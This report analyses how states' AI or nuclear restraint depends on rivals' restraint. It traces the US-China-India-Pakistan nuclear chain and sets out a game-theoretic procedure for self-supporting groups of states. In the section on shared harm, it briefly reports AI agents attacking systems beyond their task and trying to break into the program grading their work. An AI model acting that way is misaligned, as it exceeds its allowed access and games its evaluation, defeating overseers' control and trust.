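# Chained conditional restraint among rival states developing advanced AI

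## What it means for one state's restraint to depend on another's

Conditional restraint is a state's willingness to hold back from a weapon or technology only while one or more named states hold back too. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged promises of this kind over strategic arms, and each had mainly the other to watch. Restraint is harder to maintain when a third state is involved. Suppose state A would forgo the most advanced artificial intelligence if state B did, and B would forgo it if state C did, but C has promised nothing. A and B can sign a treaty and keep it while C is idle. When C's laboratories start to advance, B loses its reason to comply, and once B drops out, A loses its reason too. A's treaty with B therefore depends on a state that never signed it, and with which A may have no quarrel. Brookings' *The strategic chain* describes a nuclear precedent, which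 runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan.

*Restraint* means holding back from building or improving a capability, either fully or up to an agreed ceiling. *Renunciation* is full restraint, a commitment not to develop the capability at all. A state that caps its missiles at a thousand is therefore showing restraint but not renunciation. For AI, restraint includes the options Barnett (2026) lists in *The Closing Window*, which are slowing development, steering it in a safer direction and halting it. Barnett points out that governments would need largely the same monitoring for all three.

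A *link* exists when one state depends on another. "A depends on B" means that A will restrain itself only if B does; B may or may not care what A does. If A depends on B and B depends on C, the links form a *chain*. Links that lead back to the state where they started form a *loop*, and the smallest loop is two states that depend on each other. An *outsider* is a state that is not bound by an agreement but whose conduct matters to at least one state that is. C is an outsider to the treaty between A and B. A country that has not signed and has no AI industry, or prospect of one, is normally not an outsider, because its conduct does not matter to the states that the agreement binds.

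### Why states might limit frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write text, produce images, program computers and do much else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including people losing control of a system) and wider disruption (such as shocks to employment). The speed of progress has also become a worry. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He wants developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up.

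A limit is conceivable because frontier AI needs *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and inspectors can count it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the term to mean the chips, data centres and electricity a laboratory runs. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the finished model can then run on a few. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). The machines are also concentrated in a few places. In May 2025, the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China held 15 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI.

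*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty based on these facts. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Stanford HAI's figures put the world's AI capacity at the equivalent of about 17.1 million such chips. The ban on large training runs would set a ceiling on AI development, while today's systems would stay in use. For "superintelligence", meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, the treaty would come close to renunciation, at least until someone can show how to build it safely.

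### Rivalry and shared harm

B's restraint may depend on C's because B fears that C's advance would leave B in a worse position relative to C, or because B fears that C will build something dangerous enough to hurt everyone. Governments often voice both fears at once, but each makes B's restraint depend on C's in a different way.

Rival states compete for what scholars of international relations call *relative gains*, which a state measures against a rival's position instead of its own earlier one. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, describes competitions in which winning matters more than doing well. If a pause makes both A and B safer but ends A's lead, A gains in absolute terms but loses in relative terms, and may refuse to pause.

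Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a clear example of this dependence in September 2026, when he told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development because the United States would lose its edge to China (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). His argument concerns only China. A laboratory in Brazil or South Korea could become relevant to it if the laboratory worked for China or if its government also became a rival. Johnson also expected the American and Chinese presidents to make commitments to each other on AI, so a leader can reject stopping alone and still leave room for a bargain with the rival.

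China makes the same calculation about the United States. Writing in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who saw both American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as ways to keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Relative gains therefore affect the terms of a deal as well as its chances. For example, a freeze at present levels protects whichever state is ahead when it begins.

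Scholars have long disputed how much weight states give to relative gains. Structural realists hold that states care mostly about them, while neoliberal institutionalists think that states look mainly to their own absolute gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* tries to recast this division with a simple game. Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less once there are more than two competitors. Grieco attacked the assumptions behind that result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal). Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less among more than two states probably applies only weakly to AI, because two countries are far ahead of the rest, and Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may shape cooperation where a small number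 of states are central.

Shared harm is different because it is just as bad for the victims when the AI responsible comes from a friendly country. Amodei's main example is an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

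A state with this worry has to watch everyone capable of building such a system. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a pact without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, likely in a couple of years. These are estimates of the *lag*, the time an outsider would need to reach the capability at which the members have stopped.

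If a leader halts, a follower can take longer to catch up than the initial gap between them suggests. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. After the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up. The inputs are illustrative, but the same slowdown should occur wherever followers rely heavily on copying.

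Shared harm alone would probably not make B resume building once C raced ahead. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing. Suppose, as a simplification, that each racing state runs that chance independently. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 15 per cent if only C races, 1 − 0.85² (about 28 per cent) if B resumes, and 1 − 0.85³ (about 39 per cent) if A races too. A state that cared only about the common danger would therefore stay paused and try to stop C. Its pause would bring less safety than it had hoped for, and voters might tire of the sacrifice, but racing would only add to the danger.

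Such a state usually rejoins the race because it also believes that C would build AI carelessly or use it badly, and that it is better to get there first. Amodei (2026) combines the two fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing for a slower pace on safety grounds but rejecting a full stop, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason for rejecting a full stop is about particular rivals.

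In the model of Roussel and colleagues, conditional restraint arises from the two motives together, with rivalry making restraint harder and fear of shared harm making it easier. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Each state has a "cooperation threshold", the level of harm from losing control at which it would pause if its rival also paused, and a "unilateral break threshold", the level at which it would pause even if its rival raced. A state between its two thresholds will pause only if the other does, which is a link in the sense used here. When both states are in that position, they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone. If both fall short of their cooperation thresholds, they race even though they may recognise that the race will probably end in ruin. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause rational at a lower level of harm. The model leaves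 out State C because it covers only two states, a limit Roussel and colleagues justify by noting how few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent.

A's motive for restraint matters a good deal for its treaty with B. If A worries only about its rivalry with B, C affects A only through B, so anything that reassures B about C also protects A. But if A worries about harm that all three states would share, it has reason to care about C's conduct even when B keeps to the treaty.

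### Conditions on conduct and conditions on events

All the conditions so far concern another state's conduct, such as B holding back while C does. A government can also tie its restraint to an event. It might promise to pause when AI systems pass a stated threshold of risk, or to stay paused until there is some finding about safety. The public statement on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 takes the second form, calling for a prohibition on development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and strong public support. Amodei similarly promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

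If a state makes its restraint conditional on an event rather than on a rival's conduct, its restraint does not depend on the rival's. If A will pause when tests show that AI can design a pandemic virus, B's behaviour neither triggers the promise nor cancels it. Several states that adopt the same trigger might all stop at once without any of them waiting for another. The two kinds of condition can even have opposite effects. If C builds a system that crosses a danger threshold, A must stop if it promised to pause once any system crosses it, but is free to build if it promised to hold back only while C does.

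Serious proposals tend to use events to decide when restraint begins and conditions on each state's conduct to decide whether it lasts. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact based on shared warning signs, with enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Gan examines a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The capability level sets the start of the pause, but in Gan's analysis the pause lasts only if each government can detect a secret advance by the other and restart its own programme in time.

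If restraint depends on events, governments must agree on what has happened, and an incident-reporting hotline of the kind the White House has moved to establish with China could help with that. If it depends on conduct, they need inspection and enough time to respond. Gan finds that this time shrinks during a pause because the stock of chips keeps growing while capability stands still, so a state that secretly restarts can move faster than it could have at the beginning. In the worked example, the follower's catch-up time falls from an initial 12 months to 5.74 months after two years, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained after month 18.9. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, but a condition on conduct that two governments could accept in the first year may be unacceptable to both in the third, even if both have complied throughout.

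When a third state, C, is involved, B must also judge how far C has come and how long B can wait before responding, while A must guess what B will conclude. When does such a chain undo a deal between two states that would both prefer to keep it? Must a renunciation of frontier AI include every capable state if it is to hold for any of them?

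## The nuclear chain from the United States to Pakistan

Three of the four states in the nuclear chain have said publicly what they would need from others before they limited or gave up nuclear weapons. China addressed its terms to the two superpowers, India to all the nuclear powers, and Pakistan to India. None of these offers led to an agreement, but later events give a rough test of whether each government meant what it said.

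### China's terms for the superpowers

In June 1982 China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, told a UN General Assembly special session on disarmament that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and cut every type by half (*8th Plenary Meeting*, 1982). If they took the lead, he said, China would join the other nuclear states in halting development and production, and in reducing and finally destroying their weapons. The Carnegie Endowment volume *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* calls this China's first concrete package of proposals on nuclear disarmament.

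Huang wanted the superpowers to go first because they had the largest arsenals and, he said, they alone could wage a nuclear war. He did not think equal, simultaneous cuts would protect the weaker states. He also distrusted proposals for a freeze, since whoever gets ahead in an arms race will want to freeze it at that point. Chinese commentators now make much the same complaint about American calls to slow down AI. China did, however, promise unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against a state that had none.

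The United States and Russia have since met the numerical part of Huang's condition. The American stockpile fell from about 23,000 warheads in 1982 to about 3,700 at the start of 2025, and Moscow's also fell steeply. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. But neither country stopped improving its weapons, as Huang had also demanded, and China has enlarged its own arsenal. When President Trump spoke in August 2025 of nuclear talks with Russia and China, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that expecting China to join was neither reasonable nor realistic, because its forces were nowhere near the American level. The 50 per cent figure was probably never China's real threshold. Beijing seems to care more about the remaining gap and about American weapons that hardly existed in 1982.

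### India's refusal of a regional deal

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. That year Pakistan asked the UN General Assembly to endorse a zone free of nuclear weapons in South Asia, and India voted against it. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs explained why in a secret brief of December 1976. Officials regarded the proposal as propaganda against India's nuclear programme and complained that Pakistan had consulted nobody in the region. They also argued that a zone for South Asia alone made no sense because South Asia was part of a wider Asia-Pacific region that already had nuclear weapons. They did not specify whose weapons they meant, and the description fits Chinese, American and Soviet ones.

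In June 1988, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the UN with a disarmament plan that India would accept. The plan, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Fourteenth Meeting* (1988), called on all nations to commit to eliminating nuclear weapons by 2010, in three stages. States able to cross the nuclear threshold, which plainly included India, would agree to restrain themselves in return for a matching commitment by the nuclear powers. A new treaty would replace the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Gandhi said that India, left to itself, would not want to touch nuclear weapons.

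India therefore offered to renounce nuclear weapons if five states, including China, gave up theirs. In one way these terms were easier to meet than China's, because Gandhi asked the nuclear powers for a binding promise and visible progress. India would have restrained itself during the first stage, many years before the last warhead was gone.

The two offers were incompatible, however. Gandhi's first stage included the same 50 per cent cut in superpower arsenals that Huang had named, but it also required all production of nuclear weapons to stop immediately. China had promised to stop production only after the superpowers had acted. Even if both governments were sincere, one would have had to change its timetable.

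In May 1998 India tested again, now openly as a nuclear power. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton the same day to explain why. Without naming China, he described an overt nuclear-weapon state on India's borders that had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped another neighbour become a covert nuclear state. That neighbour was Pakistan, which he accused of attacking India three times in fifty years and sponsoring terrorism for a decade. Outlook India's *Rogue Letter* reports that the American side leaked the letter, which set off a heated exchange between India and China.

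Vajpayee wanted Clinton's understanding and presumably chose his reasons with that in mind, but he had already been worried about China. Oak (2026) describes how he had earlier pressed an Indian government to consider building a bomb, arguing that China's would alter the region's military balance. He was willing to listen to the objection that India could not afford one, but had no patience with appeals to morality and non-violence.

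China has not been willing to discuss nuclear issues with India. The Deccan Herald's *China not prepared to engage with India on nuke issues* reports that Saran, a former Indian envoy, told an audience in Singapore that China still wanted India to eliminate its weapons and join the NPT first. India says it cannot accept limits without Chinese restraint, but by Saran's account China does not accept India as a nuclear power with which it could negotiate limits.

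### Pakistan's offers to India

Pakistan's offers were simpler, and each required commitments from India but none from China. In *Letter dated 25 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Pakistan*, its UN ambassador, Kamal (1996), listed the offers Pakistan had made over the years: that the two countries make South Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, sign the NPT simultaneously, accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities simultaneously, inspect each other's sites, and agree to a two-country ban on nuclear tests. Pakistan had also proposed a South Asia without ballistic missiles.

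Pakistan could make such offers fairly safely. India had always rejected the NPT, so Pakistan was unlikely to have to honour them, and it was building a bomb in the meantime. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist who led the programme, later said that Pakistan could have exploded one by the end of 1984. Indian analysts also suspected a financial motive, since the US Congress had cut off aid in October 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear work and 40 F-16 fighters sat undelivered in the United States. In The Christian Science Monitor's *South Asian Arms Race Heats Up*, a Pakistani official said instead that the aim was to establish Pakistan's credentials as a country interested in non-proliferation. Even so, an offer made partly for show can be awkward to withdraw if the other side accepts it, and India never accepted Pakistan's.

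In June 1991 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif proposed a conference of India, Pakistan, China, the Soviet Union and the United States, an idea American officials had suggested earlier. The United States publicly supported the proposal that month, according to *1991 Pakistan Special Weapons News*. The US Congress later noted in legislation that Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States had shown interest, but that India had refused to attend.

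India refused the conference even though China would take part, because India's condition concerned China's weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor, India had "grave reservations" about the part China would play. The proposal seemed to make China a guarantor of nuclear stability in South Asia, when Indians saw it as a potential aggressor. China would have helped to supervise limits on India without accepting any itself. When the United States proposed a nine-country version in 1994, adding Britain, France, Germany and Japan, India asked whether China would have to cap its own programme, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Envoy Soothes India, Pakistan* (1994) reported.

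The same American initiative also ran into Pakistan's condition that India stop too. Washington offered to release 38 F-16s if Pakistan accepted a verifiable freeze on its nuclear programme. A Pakistani official told the Los Angeles Times that his country would not accept a "unilateral arrangement". India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the American envoy, Talbott, that he favoured a cap on Pakistan's programme but disliked the aircraft as an inducement. When Talbott asked for a better one, Rao had nothing to suggest. Talbott (1994) also reported in *India-Day 2; On to Islamabad* that Rao feared Washington did not take India's concerns about China seriously enough. In public, Rao called limits on India's own nuclear options unacceptable.

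By 1996 Pakistan had tried to meet India's wish for a wider forum. Kamal described a proposal for a conference that would include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and perhaps Germany and Japan. The proposal's specific nuclear and missile limits would still have applied only in South Asia.

Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998. Hours before the first explosions, Munir Akram, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, said that nobody could expect Pakistan to accept further non-proliferation agreements until the world had settled whether India counted as a nuclear-weapon state. Sharif then offered talks on "mutual restraint" and on Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. Both statements appear in the Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis*. Pakistan, which before the tests had proposed that both countries renounce nuclear weapons,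 was now proposing that both keep them and observe limits.

### The Brookings project of 2016

Nearly two decades later, the Brookings project brought people from all four countries together to discuss the chain as a whole. Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, and W. P. S. Sidhu, a scholar at New York University, led it for 15 months. Its members included Khalid Kidwai, who had run Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division for more than 15 years; Ajit Bhavnani, a former head of India's nuclear forces command; Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general; and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They spoke for themselves, not for their governments. For the Beijing meeting in March 2016, a scholar from each country wrote a paper on that country's strategy. The group exchanged proposals in Doha in May and went through a draft outline of the final report in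 Washington in October.

Einhorn and Sidhu described the links in guarded terms. Pakistan is "unlikely" to constrain its programmes unless India restrains its own. Without Chinese restraint, India will be "very reluctant" to limit its programmes or to accept controls with Pakistan that would narrow its options against China. China "may continue to resist" curbing its modernisation unless the United States limits the capabilities that worry Beijing. The language is weaker at the American end of the chain than at the South Asian end.

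Participants described how new American missile defences, or conventional missiles able to strike quickly at long range, could lead China to build something to counter or copy them. India might then react to China, and Pakistan to India. The group therefore suggested that restraint by the United States and China might be a precondition for certain kinds of restraint by India and Pakistan. This was a judgement by experienced people. The project had also set out to ask how much links to third countries hindered restraint compared with other causes, but its report gives no measure of either.

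The group agreed on measures much more modest than the diagnosis. It recommended that all four countries hold dialogues on proliferation, nuclear security and new technology, tell each other about nuclear accidents and serious cyberattacks, and study whether to give notice of more kinds of missile test. Some proposals went further, including a pledge not to attack one another's declared nuclear facilities and a joint political commitment with Britain, France and Russia not to test nuclear weapons. None of the four-country measures would have capped warheads, missiles or missile defences.

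In the boldest item, the United States would not try to negate China's nuclear deterrent, and China would not seek as many weapons as the United States. The group's steps for China and India were limited to talks on maritime security and disaster relief, possible notice of missile tests, and a few similar measures. India and Pakistan were to consider restraint "where feasible". The group made the least progress between China and India, where, according to the chain argument, a change is needed before India and Pakistan can move.

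Brookings left Russia out to keep the project manageable and to avoid the quarrels between Moscow and Washington. The omission matters because the chain extends beyond the United States to Russia. In his paper for the project, the American scholar Matthew Kroenig called Russia the most troublesome of the new threats to American security, and the United States has made its nuclear arms control agreements mainly with Moscow. Each country's restraint depends on the other's, so they form a loop at the head of the chain. If American restraint has to come first, Russia can affect whether any of the other states follow. Participants thought that future meetings might include Russia, Japan and South Korea.

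### Unequal links and the security trilemma

The four national papers show how differently the states regard one another. Kroenig wrote that Washington does not feel threatened by India or Pakistan. Zhao Tong, the Chinese author, wrote that China had traditionally paid little attention to the nuclear competition between those two, though India's new missiles and submarines might change that. Rajesh Rajagopalan described China as a longer-term threat to India and a more responsible state than Pakistan. Syed Muhammad Ali wrote that Pakistan's security threat came from India. The US Defense Intelligence Agency gave a similar assessment in May 2025. It said that India regarded China as its primary adversary and Pakistan as more of a secondary problem to manage, while Pakistan regarded India as a threat to its existence.

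Bargaining is difficult because each state in the chain worries about the stronger state above it, which has little reason to make concessions in return. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could each offer restraint in exchange for the other's. Pakistan can offer India something, because India worries about Pakistani weapons. India has much less to offer China, and no change to India's arsenal is likely to persuade the United States to limit missile defences.

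India and Pakistan may also form a loop of their own, with each responding to the other. The National Security Council's *Report to Congress on Status of China, India and Pakistan* (1993) says that India's programme began in earnest after its 1962 war with China, primarily in response to Chinese nuclear weapons, and only more recently became a way to counter Pakistan as well. Rajagopalan instead describes India as a reluctant nuclear power until Pakistan's progress in the 1980s forced it to act, and says it turned more of its attention to China after 1998. The two accounts may describe different decisions, the first to acquire the ability to build a bomb and the second to build one. If Rajagopalan is right about the second decision, a deal with Pakistan in the early 1980s might have removed much of India's reason for building weapons, whatever China did.

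Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, calls the mechanism that connects the links a *security trilemma*, in which a state's measures to defend itself against one rival make a third state feel insecure. In the more familiar security dilemma, two states arm for defence and frighten each other. Because a trilemma draws in a third state, a change in one country's forces can cascade through several others. His example, in the Los Angeles Times' *How to keep future cold wars cold*, is the Russian and Chinese reaction to American missile defences meant to counter Iran and North Korea.

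The papers for Brookings contain the same dispute. Kroenig insisted that American missile defences and conventional strike weapons were not aimed at the strategic balance with China or Russia and would not meaningfully affect it. Zhao listed those two technologies as China's foremost concerns about the survival of its deterrent. Both men may have reported their governments' views accurately. The United States wants protection from North Korea whatever China does, and China has to consider what the same interceptors might do against whatever remained of its small force after a first strike. To give China what it wants, Washington would have to accept more risk from North Korea, which is not in the negotiation.

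Further down the chain, India wants missiles that can reach Beijing. Ali argued that India's best and readiest missiles would work better against Pakistan than against China, and that Pakistan did not trust India's declared doctrine. If India said its missiles were meant for China, that would not reassure Pakistan much, because many of them could be fired at either country.

### How much of a build-up travels down the chain

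An article in The Asan Forum, written as Donald Trump was about to take office in 2017, argued that China and India had never sought as many weapons as their rivals. It said both wanted enough to be reasonably sure that some would survive an attack, and thought this fairly easy to achieve. The article was answering the usual fear of an arms race, which assumes that each state wants to match its rivals. Under that assumption, two states can reach a balance but three or more cannot, because each must match a possible combination of the others, and every increase by one leaves the rest short.

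China had no missile able to reach both Washington and Moscow until 1981, 17 years after its first nuclear test. India had no working means of delivering a bomb by aircraft until about 1995, 21 years after its first test. In 2016 China had roughly one warhead for every 18 in the American stockpile, and India had let Pakistan keep a slightly larger arsenal than its own, although Pakistan's economy was an eighth the size of India's.

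Geography also weakens the links. China needs very long-range missiles to hit the continental United States, but more of them would make little difference to India, whose capital is less than 450 kilometres from the border and already within range of hundreds of Chinese systems. India lacked missiles that could reach China's eastern cities, but building them would add little to the danger for Pakistan, which has only ten cities of more than a million people, all within range of weapons India already had. India also does not have to match Pakistan's battlefield weapons one for one. The article suggested that if Pakistan used twenty of them to stop Indian tanks, India could respond with two against military bases.

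The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that at the start of 2025 the United States had a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, China 600, India 180 and Pakistan 170. China had about 260 when The Asan Forum published its article, so its stockpile had more than doubled while the American one shrank by about a fifth. American warhead numbers clearly did not drive that growth, but American missile defences and precision weapons may have, and so may China's wider ambitions. The article judged a Chinese "sprint to parity" unlikely. China is still far from parity, with about one warhead for every six American ones, but the Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that it remained on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

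The prediction about India has been more accurate so far. India had about half as many warheads as China in 2016 and fewer than a third as many in 2025, so it has not tried to keep pace. SIPRI finds that India is putting more emphasis on longer-range weapons that can reach targets throughout China. This matches the article's prediction that India would change the range of its weapons more than their number. But India builds weapons slowly, and a reaction to China's expansion could take another decade to show.

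These figures are evidence about arms racing, which is different from a conditional promise. India may decline to build more when China does and still refuse to sign a ceiling while China has none, because a ceiling would prevent India from changing its mind later. The slow growth of India's arsenal is therefore compatible with the link that Einhorn and Sidhu described, but it is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that restraint will spread by example. If a large Chinese increase has affected India so little, a Chinese freeze would probably not affect it much either, unless the two governments also agreed on what India would do in return.

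### Prestige, Kashmir and Chinese help to Pakistan

Each state also had reasons for building nuclear weapons that a neighbour's restraint would not have removed. The National Security Council told Congress that India sought political and technical prestige as well as security, and that China saw its small force as the minimum it needed to remain a world power. Zhao wrote that China sometimes developed new nuclear technologies simply to master them, and that its leaders, remembering a century of foreign invasion, believed the country must not fall behind in important defence technologies.

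India also objected in principle to a treaty that left five states with nuclear weapons and policed everyone else. The defence analyst K. Subrahmanyam told The Christian Science Monitor, "If you have a right to have nuclear weapons, so have I." A Chinese freeze would not have met this objection, because China would still have had its bombs. Such objections help explain why Gandhi's 1988 offer called for an end to the whole unequal arrangement rather than for Chinese restraint alone.

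Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons partly because India's army was larger. The National Security Council judged that Pakistan meant to offset India's conventional superiority as well as deter India's bomb. Ali made the same case, citing an Indian defence budget almost seven times Pakistan's. If India had given up nuclear weapons, that imbalance would have remained, along with the dispute over Kashmir. Pakistan might still have signed the NPT alongside India, as it promised. But Kamal also wanted the two countries to negotiate a ratio of conventional forces, which suggests that nuclear measures alone would not have satisfied his government for long.

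China also helped Pakistan directly. In 1993 the National Security Council reported that Pakistan had contracted for a Chinese power reactor and might have received equipment for China's M-11 missile, possibly including the missiles themselves. In his letter, Vajpayee complained of Chinese help with the bomb itself. China's aid to Pakistan also affected India, so influence did not run only from China through India to Pakistan, as it would in a simple chain. A Chinese promise to limit its own arsenal would have addressed only some of India's complaints, and India would have wanted limits on Chinese exports too.

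China's restraint was probably necessary for India to renounce nuclear weapons, but very unlikely to have been sufficient. Vajpayee's early speeches, the American assessment of 1993 and India's question about a Chinese cap in 1994 all suggest that India's nuclear policy did depend on China's. Rajagopalan's account and India's desire for status are reasons to doubt how strong that dependence was. The argument was also convenient, since an Indian government that wanted the bomb for other reasons could cite China and expect Washington to listen.

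### Cutting a link with a security guarantee

A state that fears a rival's weapons can forgo its own, even if the rival keeps them, when an ally promises to defend it. The best evidence comes from China's neighbours after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all the usual reasons to build nuclear weapons too, but none of them has any today.

Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all considered building nuclear weapons after China's test. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told American officials within months of the test that Japan ought to have the bomb if China did, and President Johnson assured him of American protection. Japan joined the NPT in 1976. Taiwan started a secret weapons programme in the 1960s, which the United States pressed it to abandon in the 1970s and forced it to close for good in 1988. South Korea started its own in the early 1970s,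 after Washington withdrew some of its troops, and dropped it under American pressure. South Korea was chiefly worried about North Korea and American reliability, so its programme is weaker evidence about the effect of China's test than the Japanese and Taiwanese cases.

In a 2014 article on "nuclear dominoes", the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined the idea that each new nuclear state pushes others to follow. He argued that China's test did push several governments towards the bomb, and that American alarm about this produced the policies that held most of them back. If so, the number of states that stayed non-nuclear understates the influence of a neighbour's bomb, because the United States worked to counter that influence with threats to withdraw support as well as promises to give it.

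India had no such protector. After 1964 it sought assurances from the nuclear powers but received none it could rely on, and it was unwilling to join an alliance. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them already covered India. Huang argued in 1982 that if all the nuclear powers made this promise, other states would need neither the bomb nor a foreign protector. But India evidently found its rival's promise less reassuring than Japan found the promise of an ally with bases and troops on Japanese soil.

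A state protected by a guarantee depends on its ally's reliability, and it may keep the means to arm itself later. According to Zhao, many Chinese experts think that Japan and South Korea are keeping the technical ability to build nuclear weapons later. He also reported that China acknowledges that American alliances have kept both countries non-nuclear, yet regards the alliance system as a grave threat to its security. The American guarantee removed Japan's need to match China, but it also gave China another reason to arm against the United States.

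## Which groups of states can hold a deal when each has conditions

A security guarantee can remove a state's condition, as the American guarantee did for Japan. Where nobody offers a guarantee, the state's rivals have to satisfy the condition by holding back, and each of them may have conditions of its own. Knowing which states each government is waiting for is enough to work out which groups could keep an agreement. But a government's conditions only matter if it would really hold back once its rivals did.

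### Would the state restrain at all?

Game theorists separate two situations that can look alike from outside. In an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt, a state likes it best when everybody holds back, and it races only if it expects a rival to race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a state prefers to race whatever its rivals do, even though it would rather see everybody restrained than everybody racing. Conditional restraint exists only in the assurance game. These are illustrative values for one state in that position:

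| | Its named rivals all restrain | A named rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Such a state would gain from racing past rivals who hold back, but it would gain more from shared restraint. If the 3 and the 4 changed places, racing would pay better whatever the rivals did. The state would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and its promise to restrain "if you do" would be worthless unless somebody could enforce it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government between its two thresholds is in an assurance game.

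Public statements seldom reveal which game a government is in. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, begins with an ice hockey player who went without a helmet because the other players did, and who thought nobody would mind a rule forcing them all to wear one. He could have said this in either game. He only needs assurance if he would keep his helmet on once everyone else had one, but he needs a referee if he would then take it off to play a little better. An American politician who rejects a moratorium because China would get ahead could also be in either game. The answer depends on what the government would do if it were sure its rivals would hold back, and it may never have to find out. Pakistan never had to, because India never accepted its offers.

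### The rule and the elimination procedure

Among states in the assurance game, let D(i) be the list of rivals whose restraint state i requires. A group S is *self-supporting* if it contains every state in D(i) for each member i, so that no member requires restraint from a state outside the group. A state with an empty list, which would hold back whatever others did, forms a self-supporting group by itself.

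A short procedure finds the largest group of this kind:

1. Start with every state that would restrain if its conditions held. Leave out any that would race regardless.
2. Strike out each state whose list includes someone who is no longer in the group.
3. Repeat, because each removal may spoil another state's condition. Stop when a round removes nobody.

The states that remain form a self-supporting group, since otherwise there would be another state to remove. They also include every smaller self-supporting group. Suppose the procedure removed some members of a self-supporting group T. When the first of them was removed, every state on its list was in T and still present, so there was no reason to remove it. The same argument shows that the order of removal does not matter.

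The rule, the procedure and the examples with four states are original to this report, but similar reasoning is at least fifty years old. Schelling imagined people who each need 100 watts to read by. Each has a 60-watt lamp and gets the equivalent of another 30 watts from each neighbour's lamp that is on. If they sit in a circle, everyone has two neighbours and can get 120 watts, so all the lamps can stay on. If they sit in a line, the two people at the ends have only one neighbour each and get 90 watts, so they switch off their lamps. Their neighbours then have too little light and switch off too, and this continues along the line until every lamp is off.

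*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) defines a more general kind of group, which is "p-cohesive" if every member has at least a proportion p of its neighbours inside the group. A self-supporting group is the strict case, where all the states each member cares about are inside, although Morris assumed that if one player cares about another, the other cares back. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2022) gives a related procedure, an algorithm that sorts a network into communities whose members are equally inclined to act when conditions are uncertain.

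### Four states and their lists

Suppose that Pakistan will restrain itself only if India does, India only if China does, and China and the United States each only if the other does. This simplifies the historical record and assumes that all four governments are in the assurance game. The procedure then removes none of them, so all four could restrain themselves together.

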